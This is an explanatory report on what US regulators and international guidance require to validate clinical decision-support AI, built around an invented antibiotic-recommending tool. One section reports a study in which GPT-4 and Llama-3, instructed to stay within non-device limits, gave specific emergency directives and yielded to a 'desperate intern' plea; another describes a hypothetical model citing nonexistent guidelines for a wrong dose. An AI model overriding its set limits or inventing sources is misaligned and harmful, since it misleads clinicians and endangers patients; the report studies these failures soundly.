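# Validation requirements for clinical decision-support AI before deployment: what regulators and guidance documents ask for

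## What is clinical decision-support AI, and what does validating it mean?

Clinical decision-support software gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations to inform decisions about a particular patient's care. Older products follow fixed rules, such as showing an alert when two prescribed drugs interact. Newer ones use artificial intelligence, so their behaviour comes from a model trained on data. For much of this software, regulators expect the maker to show that it works before clinicians rely on it. Regulators call this validation, though software developers use the word differently.

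An ordinary product, invented here as an example, recommends an antibiotic when a hospital doctor suspects a bloodstream infection. The doctor has to choose a drug at once, but the laboratory needs a day or more to grow the bacteria and find out which drugs stop them. The software bases its recommendation on the patient's record (age, kidney function, allergies, earlier laboratory results, recent prescriptions).

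The product's intended use is the maker's description of that job. It states what the product does, for whom, on which patients and in what setting. Here it might read "recommends a first antibiotic to hospital physicians treating adults with suspected bloodstream infection, before culture results are available". Nearly everything in validation refers back to this description. If the maker changes "adults" to "adults and children", evidence from adults alone no longer covers the claim. Under US regulation, advertising and oral statements by the company's representatives can also show intent, so a sales team that pitched the antibiotic tool to children's wards would be widening its intended use. The regulation is reproduced in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator.

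Intended use also determines whether a product is a medical device, meaning one that the law places under a device regulator because of its medical purpose. The US statute covers products intended to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent disease. Software can qualify without hardware, and regulators call this "software as a medical device". Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, and the antibiotic tool is close to the boundary of that exclusion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will not enforce device rules against some software that recommends one specific approved drug to a clinician. The explanation below assumes a version of the tool that counts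 as a device.

A company could build this tool in two ways. One version estimates the chance that each of eight antibiotics will work against this patient's infection. Its possible outputs are fixed in advance. The other version uses a generative model, which produces new content in reply to open-ended input. The doctor types a question, and the software writes a paragraph naming a drug, a dose and some reasons.

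The company selling the paragraph-writing version probably built it by adapting a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company often supplies. The FDA observes that foundation models are generally not intended as medical devices, although a product built on one may be. When another company supplies the model, the device maker may know little about its design. Even the model's developer typically cannot know everything in the training data.

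Almost all practical experience is with non-generative AI products. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and the Congressional Research Service found none that appeared to be generative. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Verification and two meanings of validation

Verification means checking that a product was built to its specification. The specification for the antibiotic tool might require it never to recommend penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, to convert laboratory units correctly, and to respond within five seconds. Engineers can check each requirement with prepared test records.

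A tool could pass every such check and still be useless. For example, its specification might be based on patterns of drug resistance from one city, or its recommendation might appear on a screen that doctors open only after prescribing. Validation means showing that the finished product consistently meets the needs of its intended use, and it should reveal failures like these.

Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for a step in building the model. They commonly divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The developers then compare candidate versions on a "validation set", adjust the settings and keep the version that does best. They hold back the test set until the end. To avoid confusion between the two meanings, the FDA, in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks companies not to use "validation"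 for training or tuning when they apply to market a device. It uses "development" for training, tuning and the evaluation of tuning, and reserves the term "test data" for data used in verification and validation.

"Validated on 1,000 patients" can describe two different tests. A developer might try forty versions of the antibiotic model on the same 1,000 patient records and keep the one that scores best. Some of that score is luck, because the developer chose the version for its results on those records. Or the developer might test the model on 1,000 patients whose records played no part in building it. A reader who sees the phrase in marketing material cannot tell which test the developer ran. Even a score on held-back data measures only the model, whereas the regulator asks about the whole device, including what the doctor sees and does with it.

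The draft takes its definition from a federal regulation under which validation confirms that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". A revised rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 removed that wording. The current text, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), adopts the definitions in two international standards, ISO 13485 and ISO 9000. The FDA had described ISO 13485's requirements, taken as a whole, as substantially similar to those they replaced, so the idea in the draft is still current even though its citation is out of date.

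The regulation is legally binding and requires makers of moderate-risk and high-risk devices, and of low-risk devices automated with software, to follow the design and development clause of ISO 13485. The FDA's advice on terminology is only draft guidance.

### Three parts of clinical evaluation

The most widely shared account of what validation should cover comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators that tries to align their rules. Its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), usually cited as N41, divides the clinical evaluation of medical software into valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation. The IMDRF wrote that its documents "are not regulations", and it meant N41 as a set of principles for each country to adopt in its own way.

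Valid clinical association means a well-founded link between what the software produces and the patient's condition. For the antibiotic tool, the maker could draw much of the evidence from published studies and treatment guidelines, because microbiologists have long studied how resistance in the laboratory relates to treatment failure. The maker would have more to do if the tool produced a "resistance index" that the company had invented, since nobody would yet have shown that the index tracked anything in patients. Free text also complicates this part, because a paragraph may contain claims about the dose, length of treatment and side effects as well as the choice of drug, and each claim needs its own support.

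For analytical validation, the maker shows that the software correctly turns input into accurate, reliable and precise output. The IMDRF's use of the term covers whether the software meets its specification and whether that specification fits users' needs, so it includes verification but is somewhat broader. Testers of the antibiotic tool would run records with known correct answers, records with a missing allergy field, and records from hospitals that report kidney function in different units. They would also run the same record twice. The version that returns eight numbers should return the same eight both times. The version that writes a paragraph may change its wording, which is harmless, but it may also name a different drug, which could be harmful. The maker therefore has to decide what counts as the same answer before testing for repeatability.

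Clinical validation tests whether using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population during real care, which comes closest to what a doctor would want to know. The IMDRF allows a maker to rely on existing studies of the same intended use, existing studies of a different use if it can justify the extrapolation, or new clinical data. For the antibiotic tool, one study might compare recommendations with later culture results at hospitals that supplied no training data. A more demanding study would measure whether patients got an effective drug sooner when their doctors had the tool. The comparison with cultures costs less, but it doesn't show whether doctors follow the advice, or whether they follow it when it is wrong.

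N41 treats analytical and clinical validation as necessary for all software that is itself a medical device, and treats clinical validation as work that continues after release. The amount of scrutiny rises with risk, which the IMDRF grades from I to IV according to how serious the condition is and how much the output contributes to the decision. A bloodstream infection would be a critical condition. Software that merely informs its management falls in category II, software that drives management in III, and software that treats or diagnoses in IV. The same company could move its product up the scale by rewriting the intended use, without touching the code. (These categories are the IMDRF's own and do not correspond to the three legal classes of device in the United States.)

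### Counting right and wrong answers

Much of this evidence consists of counts. Suppose the antibiotic tool's only function is to warn the doctor when the infection is likely to resist the hospital's usual first-choice drug. Investigators run it on 200 patients and compare each warning with the laboratory's culture result. The culture result is the reference standard, the accepted answer against which they score the output. The figures are invented.

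| | Culture shows resistance | Culture shows no resistance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool warns | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Tool does not warn | 5 | 120 | 125 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of resistant infections that the tool flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-resistant infections that it does not flag, here 120 out of 150, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other. A lower warning threshold would catch some of the five missed cases but add to the 30 false alarms.

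Fifty resistant infections is a small sample, so another fifty would probably give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If investigators repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Using the common Wilson method, the interval around the 90% sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%. With 450 out of 500, it would run from about 87% to 92%. Only the larger study would support a maker's claim of at least 85% sensitivity, although both report 90%.

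How often a warning is right also depends on how common resistance is where the tool is used. In this study, 45 of the 75 warnings (60%) were right. At a hospital where only 5% of infections resist the drug, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 45 correct warnings and 190 false ones in every 1,000 patients, so fewer than one warning in five would be right. Doctors there might well learn to ignore the tool. This is one reason the intended use has to specify the setting and the patients.

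A written paragraph may not fit directly into one of these four categories, because it may name the right drug at the wrong dose or suggest two drugs without settling on one. Sometimes the laboratory culture also grows nothing, and the reference standard has to be the consensus of a panel of specialists. An adjudicator then decides whether each answer is acceptable. The adjudicator may be a person, a panel, or an automated evaluator, which is software that scores the text. If it is automated, its agreement with clinicians needs separate evidence.

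### What became of the IMDRF scheme in the United States

The FDA issued N41 as its own guidance in December 2017 and announced it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, under the title *Software as a Medical Device* (2017). It withdrew the guidance in January 2026, on 6 January according to the FDA's list, *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*, or 7 January according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Documents on the FDA's list no longer represent the agency's current thinking and remain available only for historical purposes.

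The original IMDRF document, N41, is still current. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (March 2026) lists it among the group's published documents, and the draft then in progress covered planned changes to devices, not clinical evaluation. The FDA co-chairs the working group.

In an implementation report dated 1 September 2026, almost eight months after the withdrawal, the IMDRF (2026) still listed the United States as having "Implemented" N41, which means following all its relevant elements, concepts and principles. The European Union has the same label, and the United Kingdom is "Partly Implemented". Members grade themselves, and the IMDRF does not explain the US entry. The entry may be out of date, or the FDA may believe that it still follows the principles by other means. Either way, a company applying in the United States can still organise its evidence under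 the three headings, but it cannot present N41 as current FDA policy.

### Ranks of document

The withdrawal did not change the law, because guidance is not law. Official documents about medical AI often look and read alike but differ greatly in legal force. In the United States, they rank as follows.

| Rank | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binding; Congress passes it | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
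| Regulation | Binding; the FDA makes it under a statute | Quality Management System Regulation |
| Final guidance | Not binding; the FDA's current thinking | Clinical Decision Support Software (January 2026) |
| Draft guidance | Not binding; a proposal open to comment | AI-Enabled Device Software Functions (January 2025) |
| Discussion paper | None; questions and ideas | The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices |
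| Voluntary standard | None, unless a law adopts it | ISO 13485 before the FDA adopted it |

Under the eCFR text, failure to comply with the quality regulations makes a device "adulterated" and exposes both the device and the person responsible to regulatory action. FDA guidance is generally not binding. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means suggested or recommended, but not required, and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying law. Passages that cite a specific statute or regulation are the exception, because the cited law is binding. A company that departs from final guidance has to persuade FDA reviewers some other way, and many will find it easier to follow the recommendation.

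Final guidance can also change quickly. The version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) issued on 29 January replaced one that was 23 days old. Drafts can take much longer to be finalized. The FDA published its draft on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its device guidance agenda.

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which took comments until 19 October 2026, has less standing than a draft guidance. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate even proposed expectations about evidence. The same caution applies to the FDA's 2024 background paper on generative devices, written for an advisory committee, and to its online glossary of AI terms, meant for general education.

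Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are normally voluntary. The FDA formally recognises some of them, and a company may submit a declaration that its device conforms to a recognised standard as part of its evidence. A standard becomes compulsory when a regulation incorporates it, as happened to ISO 13485 in February 2026. The FDA specified the 2016 edition, so device makers in the United States must follow that edition.

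## Which decision-support tools does US law treat as medical devices?

A company that makes clinical decision-support software for the US market has to determine whether the product is legally a medical device before it plans any validation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* explains that controls on devices can include premarket review, labelling rules, registration and a quality system. If the software falls outside the device definition, the company does not have to give the FDA any evidence before doctors start using it, and any checking is left to the hospital that adopts it.

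The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to exclude decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if the software meets four criteria. The amendment is binding law. The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in final, non-binding guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026.

### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. In shortened form, they are:

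1. Images and signals: the maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements.
2. Medical information: the maker intends it to display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies and practice guidelines.
3. Recommendations: the maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
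4. Independent review: the maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations, and not to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The images-and-signals criterion concerns raw inputs. Software is a device if it analyses an electrocardiogram trace, but may not be if it uses a cardiologist's written report of it. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a "pattern", so readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, while a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. In its examples, hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings form a pattern, but routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not.

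To decide whether an input counts as medical information, the FDA looks at whether "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to the patient's care. A genetic variant with no established link to the recommendation would not qualify. The recommendations criterion limits the exclusion to software for professionals, so software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device. The FDA also reads this criterion to cover options that inform a clinician's judgement, such as a ranked list of treatments, but not a specific output or directive.

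These tests apply to each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The law also allows the health secretary, after notice and public comment, to return an excluded function to FDA oversight by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Single recommendations and enforcement discretion

The January revision changed the treatment of software that gives one answer. Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software was a device if it gave a clinician a single output instead of a list, or if it produced a risk score for a specific disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and found that the FDA had deleted both statements but had not accepted that such software meets the recommendations criterion.

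The FDA announced enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements against a product that is legally a device. The policy applies when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

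Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendations criterion, as FDA staff repeated at a public briefing in March 2026, which the agency published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The guidance therefore does not support the law firm Cooley's statement, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, that such software can now count as "non-device". A maker may not notice the difference day to day, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need. A more immediate difficulty, which Covington raises, is that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

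The FDA also changed its reason for objecting to urgent uses. In 2022 it said time-critical software failed the recommendations criterion, but now it mainly cites the independent review criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes no practical difference, because urgent tools were already devices. But the change does seem to exclude those tools from the new policy, since a tool that fails independent review cannot qualify for discretion.

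The limit on how urgent a prediction can be remains unclear. The FDA says it would no longer exercise enforcement discretion for the cardiovascular tool if the tool predicted events in the next 24 hours. Asked about this in March, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis of the prediction, but some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still pass.

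### What the maker should tell clinicians

The independent-review criterion is the nearest thing to a validation requirement for software outside the device definition. The FDA recommends that the maker give clinicians, in the software or its labelling:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use it and for which patients;
- the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data the software needs;
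- a summary of the method, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, statistical modelling or AI;
- a description of the data behind it, so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resemble their own and whether the developers kept development and validation data separate;
- the results of clinical studies that tested the algorithm or its recommendations, including groups of patients in whom performance was untested or highly variable;
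- for each patient, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as a missing or corrupted laboratory value.

A maker may enable independent review in some other way. The January version puts more weight on readability. The FDA advises makers to show the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. It says some makers may need usability testing to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. FDA staff said in March that they had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be enough.

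Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a tool is a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. One tool ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression tool leaves these out, so it is a device. A third tool recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance, but it is still a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, how the developers separated their data or which variables influenced its advice.

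The FDA sets no minimum accuracy for this criterion, so a maker could meet it with mediocre results if it reports them clearly, but not with a secret method, however good the results. The agency also does not check the reported results before sale for software that passes, and the criterion provides for review only by the clinician.

### Changing the antibiotic tool one feature at a time

The antibiotic tool for suspected bloodstream infections is used in emergencies, so the first row of the table describes a less urgent version. A clinic doctor is treating a stable patient with a suspected urinary infection. The tool uses the patient's age, allergies, laboratory results and recent prescriptions to rank three approved antibiotics. It shows the guideline passages and patient facts behind the ranking, and the doctor has time to read them. Each later row changes one feature of this version.

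| Version of the tool | Criterion it fails | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, sources shown, no urgency | None | Not a device |
| Names a single drug | Recommendations | Device, with enforcement discretion if no other drug is clinically appropriate |
| Analyses a microscope image of the bacteria | Images and signals; medical information | Device under FDA oversight |
| Advises the patient | Recommendations | Device, unless another FDA policy relaxes enforcement |
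| Covers suspected bloodstream infection, where the doctor must choose at once | Independent review | Probably a device under FDA oversight |
| Hides which facts drove the ranking | Independent review | Device under FDA oversight |

Several antibiotics are often reasonable for the same infection. A tool that names only one of three acceptable drugs would therefore have a weak claim to enforcement discretion, even though the FDA uses an antibiotic tool as an example of the policy. The makers might do better to have the tool show all three.

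The tool is a device if it interprets the slide image itself. If a microbiologist interprets the slide and types the finding into the record, the tool can use that finding as medical information. In the FDA's own variant of the antibiotic example, the software analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections, so it is also a device.

For patient-facing software, the FDA says it will follow its existing policies, some of which relax enforcement for lower-risk functions. Its list of those policies still includes N41, despite the withdrawal.

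The version for bloodstream infections is the hardest to classify. The FDA treats an alarm for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device, but its staff said in March that use in acute care does not by itself determine whether a tool is one. The agency's antibiotic example does not specify how quickly the doctor has to choose, and it assumes that the tool meets every criterion except the one on recommendations. A company with a bloodstream product would take a risk by relying on that example, but it can ask the FDA for a formal determination instead.

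### Did the FDA read the law too broadly?

Much of the January revision addresses complaints about the 2022 guidance. Cooley (2023) observed that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute. On 6 February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, patient groups, healthcare providers and payers, petitioned the agency to rescind the document. The coalition argued that the FDA had exceeded Congress's definitions (Healthcare IT News, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the coalition also accused the FDA of trying to regulate clinical practice, which is outside the agency's authority. The coalition wanted software to be free to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and it did not want urgency alone to make a tool a device. However, MedTech Dive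 reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, found the guidance's clarity helpful.

The statute supports the FDA's critics better on single recommendations than on urgency. Its text does not require a list of options. The FDA's narrow reading appeared to rely on the plural word "recommendations", according to Covington, and many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. The text does not mention urgency either, but it requires that a professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, which someone with no time to read cannot do. The FDA therefore had a stronger argument once it moved urgency to the independent-review criterion. The agency gave the industry much of the outcome it wanted on single recommendations but kept its own interpretation of the statute.

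The FDA is concerned about urgent decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA says the bias grows under time pressure. Cooley objects that the only evidence the agency cites is a 2004 aeronautics paper, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent in medicine. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, notes that researchers have documented automation bias in clinical settings as well as in aviation and nuclear operations.

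Others worry that the FDA now reviews too little. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency was at times too conservative in overseeing low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. A commentator in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gave the examples of a language model's wrong recommendation that the doctor fails to catch and a risk calculator with a software bug. The FDA made the changes without first asking for public comment, so neither side had a formal chance to argue over particular examples.

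### Can a clinician review a language model's reasons?

In the guidance, the FDA mentions AI only in passing, as one method that a maker might disclose. In March, FDA staff said that software using a large language model may meet the independent-review criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. They did not describe a product that does so.

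Xu argues that generative models fail the criterion in three ways. First, doctors cannot inspect the long series of probability calculations that produces an answer, and the explanation the model writes afterwards is just more output. Second, the citations may be invented, or genuine but not support the claim. Third, confident wording hides the model's uncertainty.

In one of Xu's invented cases, an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a raised creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL (a sign of reduced kidney function) needs the blood thinner apixaban. The drug's prescribing information calls for the lower dose of 2.5 mg twice daily if a patient meets two of three conditions: age of at least 80, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three, but the model recommends 5 mg and supports it with guideline text that does not exist. A doctor can find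 the mistake quickly by checking the prescribing information, but will probably miss it if they read only the model's explanation.

The same case suggests that the objection about hidden calculations is overstated. In the guidance, "basis" mostly means information outside the model, such as sources, patient data and study results. A doctor can check a dose against the label without knowing how the model arrived at it. But the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it faulted the mammogram tool for not showing the key variables. A language model can list the variables it supposedly used, but a doctor cannot directly check whether the list is true.

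*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well language models support clinical claims with passages copied word for word from a source. Asking for a passage that supported every point in a claim, rather than a short passage, raised strict support by 11.3 percentage points on average. Differences between models were much larger. With the stricter instruction, gpt-5-mini scored 94.7% for verbatim quotation and gpt-4.1-mini 21.1%. Both are small, older models, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current ones. But they suggest that a doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation depends on the particular model and its instructions, so a maker would have to test this in the finished product.

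An exact quotation also helps only if the doctor reads it, and it cannot reveal a warning that the model left out. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* notes that researchers have rarely examined how clinicians supervise these outputs. For now, a maker has little published evidence to support a claim that its language model meets the independent-review criterion, and would need to observe doctors trying to find the model's mistakes.

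### Telling a language model to stay outside the device definition

A maker might try to keep a general-purpose model outside the device definition by instructing it not to give specific directives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether this works in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was an unauthorised decision-support tool in a doctor's office. Their instructions allowed it to support a professional's judgement but not to replace that judgement or issue specific directives, especially in an emergency.

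The researchers next asked each model about preventive care, then about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they sent a plea from a "desperate intern", designed to make the model break its instructions. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 answers per model for each type of request. They repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance. The table shows the share of final answers that gave device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

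| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Neither prompt reliably kept the models within the rules, but the exact percentages are less certain. Llama-3's 52% is 13 answers out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 70%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the answers came from only five scenarios. The longer prompt may not have caused the jump from 36% to 76%. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), reported the short prompt with the May 2024 models only, so the researchers probably ran the longer prompt on the October versions.

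Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. This seems inconsistent with their table of selected answers, which includes Llama-3 outputs suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke until a scan has ruled out bleeding.

No one appears to have replicated the study, and both models it tested are now old. The January 2026 guidance would change some of the scoring, because the FDA may now exercise enforcement discretion over a single recommendation when there is no urgency, but it would not change the scoring of the emergency answers. An open-ended tool can therefore move from a permitted use to a regulated one when the doctor asks a new question.

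The study does not show that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was legally a device, because that depends on intended use, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested the models on a task outside it. In their 2024 version, they described the outputs as violating FDA requirements, but in the published paper they use the more accurate term "device-like". They attribute the models' unregulated status to disclaimers that the products are not for medical advice.

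Such disclaimers have become rare in models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language-model outputs in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. A company may still keep a disclaimer in its terms of use, but that is only one sign of how the company intends its product to be used. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, already includes diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA should regulate it as a device. The January guidance contains no new policy on consumer health chatbots. Covington expected the FDA to address them, if at all, in a separate policy on software functions and mobile apps, which the agency planned to revise in the 2026 fiscal year.

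## What must a developer show the US regulator before sale?

If the FDA actively regulates decision-support software as a device, the maker usually needs the agency's authorisation to sell it, although some low-risk types are exempt. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides three main routes to authorisation, and the law sets what the maker must prove for each.

Most makers use the route known as 510(k), after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate does not have to use AI, so the maker of the antibiotic tool could try to claim equivalence to an older rule-based program for choosing antibiotics, if one were on the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues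 (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people, and that nearly all AI devices came to market this way. Weak evidence for one device can also affect the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes chains of predicates in which many of the earlier devices never had rigorous clinical validation.

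The De Novo route is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type and may attach special controls, which are binding requirements for later devices of that type. Other makers can then use 510(k) and cite the first device as their predicate.

Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the most evidence. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies. The FDA can make approval conditional on further work, such as monitoring.

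### The draft guidance of January 2025

None of these legal standards specifies how to test an AI model. The FDA's most detailed advice is its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which it issued on 7 January 2025 and has still not finalised. Some of what the FDA asks for in the draft is already binding under other rules, as the table shows.

| What the maker provides | Standing |
|---|---|
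| Proof of substantial equivalence, or of safety and effectiveness | Law |
| Design validation and risk management under the quality regulation | Law, for the devices the regulation covers |
| Labelling with adequate directions for use | Law |
| Cybersecurity information for devices that meet the legal definition of a "cyber device" | Law, with final guidance on how to comply |
| Human factors testing of critical tasks | Final guidance |
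| Separate test data, confidence intervals and subgroup results | Draft guidance for AI devices; some older final guidance overlaps |
| A model card | Optional, even under the draft |

Much of the draft expands on "good machine learning practice", a short list of principles for developers. The FDA quotes the seventh principle of its own list, which is about testing the "Human-AI team" and not only the model. The IMDRF published an international version with ten principles in January 2025. It also covers representative data, independent test sets, suitable reference standards and clear information for users. Neither list is binding, and neither covers details such as how many hospitals to test in or what to put in the application. The draft is more useful on such details.

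The draft ends with a worked example of a fictitious program that screens adults for "Disease X" using a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG). The reference standard is an ultrasound scan of the heart done within 30 days. The example shows what the FDA expects at each step, but it also contains some mistakes.

### Risks and data

The FDA asks for a risk management file that covers everyone who handles the device, from the technician who installs it to the doctor who interprets the result. It refers makers to two standards, ISO 14971 on risk management for devices and AAMI CR34971, which applies ISO 14971 to AI. The agency is especially concerned about missing or confusing information. For example, a doctor may not know that a tool performs worse on one form of a disease, or may not notice that it has started to fail.

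According to the FDA, disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If the antibiotic tool missed most resistant infections in dialysis patients, the maker might have to fix the tool or exclude those patients from its intended use, rather than just describe the problem in the manual.

The FDA asks which hospitals supplied the training and test data, when they supplied them, how the maker selected the patients, and how it dealt with missing values. One reason is that models can learn irrelevant patterns. If dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside suspicious moles before photographing them, a model may learn to recognise rulers instead of melanoma, and it will still pass the test if the test photographs also contain rulers.

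The FDA says test data should generally come from sites other than those used in development, and that developers should not have access to the test data while they build the model. It generally considers data from a single site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A developer that relies on data from foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

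The rules for cleaning training data and test data also differ. Developers may remove incomplete or duplicate records before training, but they should process test records only as the finished device will in use. If the antibiotic tool will receive records with no kidney result, some of the test records should lack one too.

The maker also has to justify its reference standard. For the antibiotic tool, it must explain how the investigators treated cultures that grew nothing or gave an unclear result. If a panel of clinicians supplied the answers, the FDA wants to know their qualifications, what information they saw, whether they knew the device's output, and how often they disagreed. Disagreement within the panel limits what any test can show, because a tool cannot meaningfully agree with the panel more closely than its members agree with one another.

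Finally, the maker should describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. If the maker started from a pre-trained model, it should also identify the pre-training data. This is reasonable to ask of a company that trained its own image classifier, but a company that builds on another firm's foundation model will often be unable to provide the information.

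### Testing the finished device

The FDA wants the maker to write its study protocol and statistical plan before the test begins. The plan states the main outcomes, the result that would count as success, and the reason for the number of patients. It should also blind the people who determine the reference standard to the device's output, and the device's users to the reference standard. The FDA also asks which version the maker tested and how it differs from the one it will sell, to rule out changes the maker made after seeing the results.

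The maker chooses an accuracy target and justifies it clinically, for example from published studies, because the draft sets no minimum for all devices. In the Disease X example, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. The fictitious maker tests 25,000 patients, of whom 5,000 have the disease. The model finds 4,200 of them, so its sensitivity is 84%, with an interval from 82.9% to 85%. It also flags 3,400 people without the disease, so its positive predictive value is about 55%, with an interval from 54.1% to 56.4%. Both results pass. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis that compares the 84% with the target and ignores the interval.

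The right study depends on the product. For a tool that predicts an outcome, the FDA mentions following patients over time and checking calibration. If the antibiotic tool returned probabilities, good calibration would mean that drugs given an 80% chance of working did work in about 80% of those cases. The draft's metrics suit categories and numerical scores, while the FDA's 2026 discussion paper addresses free text.

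For many decision aids, the developer must show more than the accuracy of the software alone. In medical imaging, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software. An equivalent study of the antibiotic tool would measure whether doctors choose an effective drug more often when they use it.

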